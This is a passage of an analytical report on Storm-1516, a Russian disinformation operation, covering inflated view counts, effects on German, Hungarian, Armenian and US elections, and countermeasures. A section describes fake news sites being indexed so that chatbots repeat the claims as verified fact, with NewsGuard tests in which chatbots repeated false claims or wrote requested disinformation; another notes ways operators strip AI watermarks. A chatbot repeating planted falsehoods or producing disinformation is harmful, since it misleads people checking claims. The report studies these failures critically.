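The published figures for reach vary widely, partly because some cover one post and others cover a whole campaign.

| False story | What was counted | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Walz assaulted a pupil (2024) | The video, in under 24 hours | Over 5 million |
| A story about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu | One post | At least 2.3 million |
| James Talarico assaulted a pupil (2026) | One post | Over 1.3 million |
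| Armenia would hand over territory | All posts found | 24.13 million |
| Pashinyan's wife was dating a Muslim man | All posts found | 7 million |

The well-known Storm-1516 fakes are mostly the ones that spread widely. The video that accused Marcus Faber of spying for Russia attracted little attention, and news reports are less likely to cover failures like this. Readers who know only the famous cases will therefore overestimate how far a typical story travels.

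A view is a weak measure of attention because it means only that a post appeared on a screen, perhaps as someone scrolled past. One person who sees five posts about the same story can produce five views, and automated accounts can produce many more. People who watch a video to laugh at it or debunk it count the same as people who believe it.

If a third of the 24.13 million views for the territory story were automated and each real viewer saw four of the posts, the real audience would be about 4 million people. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show how an accurately reported view count in the tens of millions can represent a much smaller audience.

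Russian operators are known to inflate view counts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of Russian bots on X. Their clips gained up to 200,000 views in the first hour and then no more, and they had almost no likes or reposts. The clips appear to come from Matryoshka, not Storm-1516, so the finding is a reason to treat Storm-1516's view counts with caution but does not prove that they are false.

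In the Armenian data, the 15 campaigns that DFRLab examined most closely generated 149.5 million views across 475 posts but only 175,781 interactions, such as likes and reposts, or about 1.2 per thousand views. This low rate could mean that many of the views were fake, or that real people saw the posts and didn't care.

The rate also differed a lot between stories. The story about Pashinyan's wife had far fewer views than the other two, and less than a third as many as the territory story, but its posts averaged 751 interactions, compared with 434 for the territory story and 142 for the genocide story. Gossip about a politician's marriage evidently gave people more to react to than a claim about foreign policy, which most readers outside the region would struggle to assess.

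View counts can also be too low. They leave out screenshots, copies on other platforms and people who hear the claim from a friend or a politician, and nobody can count all of these. X removed the original posts of the videos about Talarico and Sherrod Brown, but MPR News reported that copies were still online a week after the Talarico videos first appeared, some with hundreds of shares.

Another measure of reach is a story's share of the online conversation about its subject. Clemson researchers found that, in the 48 hours after it was planted, the claim that Zelensky had an Egyptian journalist murdered appeared in 35 percent of X posts containing the word "Zelensky". The Cartier story briefly made up 11 percent of online conversation about the Zelenskys, according to *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*.

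These shares are more informative than raw views because they compare the story with everything else people were saying. A third of the posts about a wartime president is a remarkable amount for an invented murder. But the share includes posts from the operation's own accounts and from people saying the story is false. The figures show that a fake can crowd out other subjects for a day or two, which may help Russia even if many readers reject it.

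### Four elections

#### Germany

Before Germany's election on 23 February 2025, the operators registered more than a hundred web addresses and spread false stories about Robert Habeck, immigration and missing ballots. In February they also began targeting Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which their stories tended to favour, doubled its share of the vote to 20.8 percent. Merz's party still came first, and he became chancellor.

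In *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*, Stephanie Baker says the effect is hard to measure but that disinformation probably swayed some voters at the margin, and she points to the AfD doubling its vote share. This is weak evidence, because the doubling is measured from the 2021 election, and the AfD was already polling above 20 percent at the start of 2024, long before the first fake stories about the 2025 election appeared. Immigration, inflation and an unpopular government are more obvious explanations for most of the rise. A small Russian contribution is possible, but we can't detect it from the election result.

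The operators targeted Germany again in 2026. Hock reports that they tried to stir up opinion before the state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, and that their network of influencers sometimes reaches a large audience.

#### Hungary

The Hungarian campaign of spring 2026 was larger relative to the country's size, with several dozen items. The Active Measures Newsletter Podcast's *Storm-1516 and the Hungarian Election with Darren Linvill* lists corruption, money laundering and military conscription among the subjects, along with hostile claims about Ukraine. The episode's description calls the methods low-cost and high-engagement.

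Péter Magyar and his Tisza party won anyway. If the operation was meant to keep Viktor Orbán in office, it clearly failed. That doesn't prove the stories had no effect, since Magyar might have won by more without them. But Hungarian voters had 16 years of first-hand experience of Orbán in power to weigh against a video from an unfamiliar website.

#### Armenia

The operators spread 45 campaigns about Armenia between June 2025 and June 2026, when the country held its parliamentary election. Many portrayed Pashinyan as a threat to Christianity or accused him of giving up territory. The campaigns received 149.5 million views, about fifty times the population of Armenia, but view counts don't determine election results.

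Most of those views probably came from outside Armenia. In the sample of 15 campaigns, 91 percent of the posts were in English, and only two campaigns included anything in Armenian. Of the 224 posts whose country DFRLab could identify, 118 came from the United States and 20 from Britain. DFRLab concludes that the campaigns' main purpose was to influence how outsiders and Armenians abroad saw the government.

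The conclusion fits the posts on X, but X was only part of the effort. The 18 Armenian-language websites linked to Storm-1516 suggest that the operation wanted to reach Armenian readers. The sites' audience is much harder to measure. The Armenian election would be a poor test of the English-language posts' influence, since most of the people who saw them could not vote in it.

#### The United States

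The accusation against Talarico is the best-documented example from the 2026 midterms. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of the Republicans' donors, describes how it spread. Somebody created the fake X account in September and waited a month before posting the videos. Fifteen bots shared them at once, then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared them too, and by the next day they had more than 500,000 views. One post later passed 1.3 million views.

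CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) projected that Talarico would defeat the Republican Ken Paxton and take a seat that Democrats had wanted for years. Two years earlier, Tim Walz had faced nearly the same accusation and lost. These results reveal little about the fakes' effect, because the two races also differed in almost every other way.

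Meduza reports that two Democratic lawmakers told Politico about a classified report on Moscow's use of AI to undermine trust in candidates and elections. US intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems. The report covered Russian efforts in general, and the lawmakers did not say in their account that the campaign had changed anyone's vote.

### Does wide reach make the fakes dangerous?

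It is reasonable to worry about Storm-1516 without proof that it has changed an election. A few thousand votes can decide a close race, and an effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect among the other influences on voters. The operators lose little when a story fails, so they need to succeed only occasionally. Repetition may also matter more than any single video. Somebody who rejects the stories about the yachts, the casino and the hotel may still come away with a vague feeling that Zelensky is corrupt.

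Politicians can also do harm by repeating the stories, whether or not they believe them. When a senator cites a fake purchase in an argument about military aid, other lawmakers and journalists have to spend time on it. The people named in the stories are harmed even if nobody changes their vote. Haya Akbik, the former intern whose picture appeared in the clip about Sherrod Brown, told the Associated Press in a story carried by MPR News that the clip harmed the senator as well as her own reputation.

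The sceptical case is that people can see a story without being persuaded by it. A video about Zelensky's yachts is most likely to reach people who already dislike him, since they follow the accounts that share it. They may enjoy and repost it without changing their opinion. The low interaction rates, the inflated counts elsewhere on X and the defeats in Hungary and Texas suggest that millions of views can have very little effect.

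In the survey experiment with DC Weekly's articles, readers became more likely to agree with an article's main claim. But the researchers had given them the article and asked straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the fakes change minds in everyday life. A voter who glances at a post among hundreds of others may forget it by the evening, and even one who believes the claim may not vote differently because of it.

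To measure the effect on votes, a study would need to compare people who saw the stories with similar people who did not. This is difficult because those who saw them had usually chosen to follow different accounts and probably already held different views. Researchers could survey the same voters before and after a campaign and combine their answers with records of what appeared in their feeds. They would need platforms or volunteers to provide those records, and many participants to detect a small effect.

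There is no good evidence that Storm-1516 swung an election, and it is very unlikely to have caused a swing large enough to explain the AfD's result. The evidence that it influences public debate is considerably stronger, because people can check both Vance's remarks and the 35 percent of posts about Zelensky. But that influence sometimes ended within days, and Vance might have found another argument without the false story about the yachts.

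### Do chatbots repeat the stories?

AI chatbots could give the stories another audience. According to The Ukrainian Week, the operators put a false story on a fake news site, a search engine indexes the page, and a chatbot uses it to answer a question. The user sees a neutral summary without the bad lip-syncing or spelling mistakes that might have exposed the original as fake. Odessa Journal reports that major chatbots have repeated the operation's claims as verified facts and cited its websites as sources.

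NewsGuard ran the most relevant test in June 2024. It chose 19 false claims linked to Dougan's network and asked ten leading chatbots about each one in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request to write disinformation. This produced 570 answers:

- 152 repeated the false claim.
- 29 repeated it with a warning.
- 245 debunked it.
- 144 did not answer the question.

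The chatbots repeated the claims in about 32 percent of cases, so the fake sites could mislead them, but this figure doesn't measure the error rate ordinary users would have seen. A third of the prompts openly asked for disinformation, and a chatbot that complied may have followed instructions too readily rather than been misled. Companies have since replaced all of those models, so the figure is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

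A better-known NewsGuard test from March 2025 produced almost the same figure, so the two tests are easy to confuse. In the NewsGuard test, ten chatbots repeated false claims about 33 percent of the time. But the test used 15 claims spread by the Pravda network, a separate group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, so it does not measure Storm-1516's success.

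VIGINUM found that the Pravda network, which it calls Portal Kombat, had relayed the stories from at least 15 of Storm-1516's 77 operations. A chatbot could therefore repeat a Storm-1516 fabrication while citing a Pravda site. To separate the two networks' influence, a test would have to record both where the claim came from and which page the chatbot relied on. The Pravda sites may even be a better way for Storm-1516 to reach chatbots than its own sites, because many of its own disappear within weeks and a chatbot that searches the web can't cite a page that no longer exists.

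Few people are likely to ask a chatbot about Zelensky's yachts unless they have already heard the story. The chatbot's answer matters most for those who are unsure and want to check. If it repeats the claim, they may end up believing the false story.

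## What have AI companies, platforms and governments done, and has it worked?

AI companies, platforms and governments have caused Storm-1516 some expense and trouble, but they have not stopped it. Most of their measures either targeted something the operators can easily replace, such as a website or an account, or came after the election they might have protected. X could probably do more than anyone else, because most of the stories circulate there, but it has acted only sporadically.

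### Bans by AI companies

No AI company seems to have announced a ban on accounts it linked to Storm-1516 or CopyCop, though some may have closed accounts quietly. Dougan's sites had trouble reaching Western AI systems in spring 2024, but nobody has said publicly which company was responsible or whether it knew who he was. If this was a ban, it hindered the operators for a few months at most, until Dougan had his own server.

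Banning accounts works better while operators still depend on the AI company. In 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from a different Russian campaign. Its investigators had started with AI-generated social media posts and then found a website full of copied academic work. An AI company has no comparable starting point if the operators run the model themselves in a Moscow apartment.

Meta's licence for Llama 3, the model that Dougan probably used, prohibits disinformation, but Meta can't enforce the licence in Russia or recall copies that people have downloaded. Meta could withhold its newer models, but this would make little difference to the fake newspapers, because a small model from 2024 rewrites news articles well enough for the operators.

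AI companies may have more influence over the videos. Researchers don't know which tools the operators use to make them, and some could be commercial. A company that sells synthetic voices can refuse to clone a well-known politician, but Storm-1516 rarely needs that. Most of its narrators don't have to sound like a particular person, so its requests look like any other customer's. The company could do more after a fake appears, if it keeps records that let it check whether its software generated the voice and who paid for it.

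### X's community notes

X relies largely on community notes, short corrections that volunteers write and other volunteers rate. Bloomberg's reporters found that fewer than 20 percent of the nearly 200 fakes they identified had a note, according to *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*.

The low figure is partly a result of how the system works. X does not simply publish the notes with the most votes. At its core, the software predicts how each volunteer will rate each note:

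predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously the volunteer tends to rate, and iₙ is how helpful people in general find the note. The terms fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the volunteer and the note, which the software estimates from past ratings. X normally shows a note only if iₙ reaches about 0.4. If supporters of Ukraine like a note and opponents don't, the software attributes the difference to viewpoint and iₙ stays low.

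Requiring approval from people in different political camps stops one camp from pushing through misleading notes about the other, but an accurate note can also fail because people disagree about its subject. A note explaining that Zelensky did not buy a yacht needs approval from some of the people most inclined to think he did. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) examines this difficulty with polarising topics, and notes that Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a system based on the same algorithm.

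*More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reports on a study of the whole Community Notes system. Its figure counts notes, whereas Bloomberg's counts posts, and one post can attract several notes that never appear. Storm-1516's fakes may therefore have been no less likely to get a published note than other disputed posts on X. That would make the problem harder to fix, because X would have to change how it handles false claims in general.

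Bloomberg's figure also doesn't measure how quickly the notes appeared, and a note added after two days does little for people who saw the video in the first few hours.

### Suspended accounts and surviving posts

X has removed some of the accounts that spread the stories. While Bloomberg was investigating, about 20 frequent spreaders disappeared from the platform. X also banned Johnny Midnight, the account that had posted the most fakes, after the reporters contacted the platform's management. Meduza reports that X reinstated the account a week later without comment. X may have decided on appeal that the account had broken no rule, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell what leads to a permanent ban.

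Some of the most successful posts have stayed online for a long time. The Ukrainian Week found that in June 2026 the post about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, still had no warning label after at least 2.3 million views. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes a June 2025 post by Jim Ferguson, a British politician who once ran for parliament with the Brexit Party, which claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in the Burj Khalifa. It had about two million views and was still up when RFE/RL's reporters checked the following year. A second post, from an account called Concerned Citizen, had about 1.5 million views.

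X removed the original videos about James Talarico and Sherrod Brown before the 2026 midterms. It may respond faster when a fake accuses an American candidate of a crime shortly before a vote, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Gnida Project reported that the operators also began using paid advertisements on Facebook before Armenia's election in June 2026. These should be easier to block than ordinary posts, because Meta reviews advertisements before they run and has to charge somebody for them, which gives it more information about who is behind them.

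Taking down websites has had limited effect. The Ukrainian Week reports that the FBI seized 32 web addresses from a related Russian network in 2024, and that the content was back at new addresses within days. Storm-1516's operators lose even less when a site is taken down, because they now build many of their sites for a single story. Recorded Future's findings up to September 2025 suggest that the operation was not under serious pressure, which would probably have forced it to change its methods more.

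### The European fine against X

The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. The European Commission penalised X for a paid blue checkmark that it considered misleading, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers getting data, not for hosting Russian fakes.

All three are indirectly relevant to Storm-1516. Johnny Midnight has a blue checkmark, and researchers need data from X to work out how many real people see the fakes. But X could fix everything in that decision and still leave the false stories online. The Commission is separately investigating how well X deals with information manipulation, including whether community notes are effective. That part of the investigation could matter much more, and it was still going on in May 2026.

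### Sanctions and diplomatic protests

The United States sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) and Valery Korovin on 31 December 2024. In December 2025, the EU sanctioned several people, including Dougan, and Britain sanctioned the CGE. According to Meduza, the EU has also sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and Western countries have sanctioned Alexander Dugin.

Such sanctions freeze any property a person has in the country that imposes them and forbid people there to send that person money. The EU also bans the people it sanctions from entering. These penalties are serious for someone with property in Europe, but Dougan was poor and lived in Moscow, so he had very little there to lose.

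The sanctions may work better on people outside Russia. A European influencer or web company that knowingly does paid business with Dougan now risks breaking the law. The operation depends on such people to post its stories, and some of them may decide that €100 is not worth the legal risk. However, the sanctions can deter them only if they know who is paying, and the operators usually pay through intermediaries.

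The network showed no sign of slowing down after the American sanctions, and four weeks later it registered its batch of 35 American-themed websites. The United States also sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the Kremlin contractor behind Doppelganger, in March 2024. The EU and Britain have sanctioned it too. But according to RFE/RL, leaked documents show it was still running campaigns in June 2025 and planning to influence Armenia's election. A contractor that works for the Russian state and is paid in Russia can operate without a Western bank account.

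Diplomatic protests have been slow and mild. Hock reports that the German government summoned the Russian ambassador in December 2025 over interference in the federal election, ten months after the vote. The summons put Germany's accusation on record but imposed no meaningful penalty on the GRU. In 2026 the operators targeted two German state elections.

Western governments found it easier to act against Russia's official media than against covert campaigns. The EU could ban the broadcasters RT and Sputnik by name and order companies to stop carrying them. Covert campaigns offer a "plausible deniability that complicates counter-influence efforts", Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told BBC News in *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026). The ban on RT may have made covert operations more attractive to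 Russia, though Russia had run them long before the ban and Storm-1516 appeared well over a year after it.

### The closure of American monitoring bodies

In 2024, American agencies warned the public about some of the fakes while they were still spreading. On 31 October, a video appeared in which supposed Haitian immigrants said they had voted illegally in Georgia. The next day, the FBI and two other federal agencies said that Russian influence actors had made it. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, gave the claim its lowest rating and lists it among at least five falsehoods that researchers attributed to Storm-1516.

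The United States has since dismantled the units at the FBI, the State Department and the intelligence agencies that worked on foreign influence. Stephanie Baker therefore expected far fewer public warnings before the 2026 midterms, although she thought Russia would target the elections aggressively.

Private groups did much of the work of identifying the fakes and their source instead. Lead Stories exposed the Talarico and Brown videos within days, and Graphika, NewsGuard and Clemson University attributed them. These groups can compare accounts and videos, but they can't intercept Russian messages or trace a bank transfer as an intelligence agency can. An official warning also reaches local newspapers and television stations that have never heard of Graphika. But many Republicans saw the old government units as a threat to free speech and might not have believed their warnings about fakes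 aimed at Democrats.

### The EU's duty to label deepfakes

Two rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act are relevant to Storm-1516. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to disclose that it is artificial. Professional users must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million, or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher.

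The other rule requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a way that software can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies extra time to do this for generators already on the market, but it did not propose delaying the duty to disclose deepfakes.

The EU's labelling rule covers users outside the EU, including in Russia, if people in the EU see the output. Dougan's fake newspapers should therefore tell French readers that a language model wrote the articles. But the operators won't label a false witness, because the label would give viewers a reason not to believe him. They are already willing to ignore sanctions and impersonate the BBC, so a labelling rule is unlikely to deter them. To enforce it, a European regulator would have to prove who they are and then collect a fine from people in Russia.

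The operators can also avoid the marks that AI tools add to files by switching off marking in software on their own server. Recording a video from a screen may remove marks that a commercial tool has added. Users who share a fake in their spare time don't have to label it.

Even full compliance with the law would not affect many of the stories. The law defines a deepfake as something that resembles existing people, places or events, so a wholly invented whistleblower arguably falls outside the definition. It also doesn't cover an actor in the snow at Courchevel or a genuine BBC interview placed next to a false claim. If honest producers label their work, some viewers may assume that unlabelled videos are real.

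The marking rule is more promising than the disclosure rule because it doesn't depend on the operators' honesty. If they use a commercial voice generator and fail to remove its mark, X or Facebook could detect the mark automatically. The platform would still have to decide what to do with the video, since many harmless clips have synthetic narrators.

### Debunking and early warnings

Fact-checkers now debunk Storm-1516's videos quickly, but the videos usually spread faster. According to bb.lv, the fake BBC report about a stolen Cézanne drew hundreds of thousands of views within hours, but Schumann and France 24 debunked it about three days after it appeared on X. Three days is fast when journalists have to trace footage and get an answer from the BBC, but by then most people who saw the video on the first day were probably no longer paying attention to it.

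There is good evidence that corrections work on people who read them. For *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran experiments in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa. Fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects remained two weeks later. Seeing the false claim without a correction raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

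These results also weaken the objection that debunking a fake does more harm than good by repeating it. For a reader who sees both, the correction has a much larger effect than the claim. But the researchers made sure that participants saw the correction, whereas most people who scroll past a fake never see one. None of the claims tested came from Storm-1516.

The objection is more convincing for a story that has hardly spread. Few people had noticed the video accusing Marcus Faber of spying for Russia, so a prominent article about it would have introduced most of its readers to the accusation. Fact-checkers can reasonably wait until a story moves beyond the accounts that always share such stories. But if they wait too long, a politician may repeat it first, as JD Vance did with the yacht story.

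Publicity can also help the people behind a fake to impress their employers. The Social Design Agency's internal report on the Burj Khalifa story, created five days after the video went online, mentions that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation had debunked it, but still estimates a potential audience of 86 million and credits 19 "project contractors" with more than 10 million views. RFE/RL could not verify these numbers, and the agency had an obvious interest in reporting high ones. Bloomberg attributes the story to Storm-1516, but whoever made it, the agency evidently presented the campaign as a success despite the debunking.

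Exposing the whole operation, rather than correcting a single story, should help people debunk later stories faster. VIGINUM's May 2025 report lists the operations it attributed to Storm-1516, which lets journalists and other researchers recognise repeated plots, performers and websites. Such exposure may also make editors abroad more careful about paid articles, though nobody seems to have measured that.

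The exposure did not visibly protect France and Germany. NewsGuard counted 12 false claims against the two countries in the first half of 2025, with 97 million views, and 18 in the second half, with 147 million. Average views per claim barely changed, from about 8.1 million to 8.2 million. The report's date doesn't fall exactly between the two halves, and some of the views may be fake, but a large drop in reach would probably have shown up.

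### The rise in output

Storm-1516's output doubled in the first quarter of 2026, after the United States had sanctioned the CGE, VIGINUM had published its report and the EU had sanctioned Dougan. The measures did not reduce the number of stories below its earlier level, but they may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how many stories the operators would have released without them. The Hungarian election and cheaper AI tools could have raised output enough to hide any reduction.

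Some of the measures were also too recent or too narrow to have much effect that quarter. The EU sanctioned Dougan only weeks before the quarter began, and he may no longer have been running the websites. The deepfake rule did not apply until August.

Figures for one region can also be misleading. NewsGuard recorded four claims against France and Germany in the first two months of 2026, or two a month, down from three a month in the second half of 2025. The drop followed the EU sanctions, but the operators were busy with Hungary and Armenia at the time, and by August they were targeting French presidential hopefuls again.

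The number of stories is also a poor test of measures that aren't meant to reduce it. Community notes and fact-checks are meant to change what people believe, and suspending an account is meant to limit how many people see a story. Johnny Midnight's week off X was a small natural experiment on the effect of suspension. If the account matters as much as its follower count suggests, stories released that week should have drawn fewer views than those just before and after it. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. At that spring's pace, it would cover only about seven stories, so one viral video could hide the effect.
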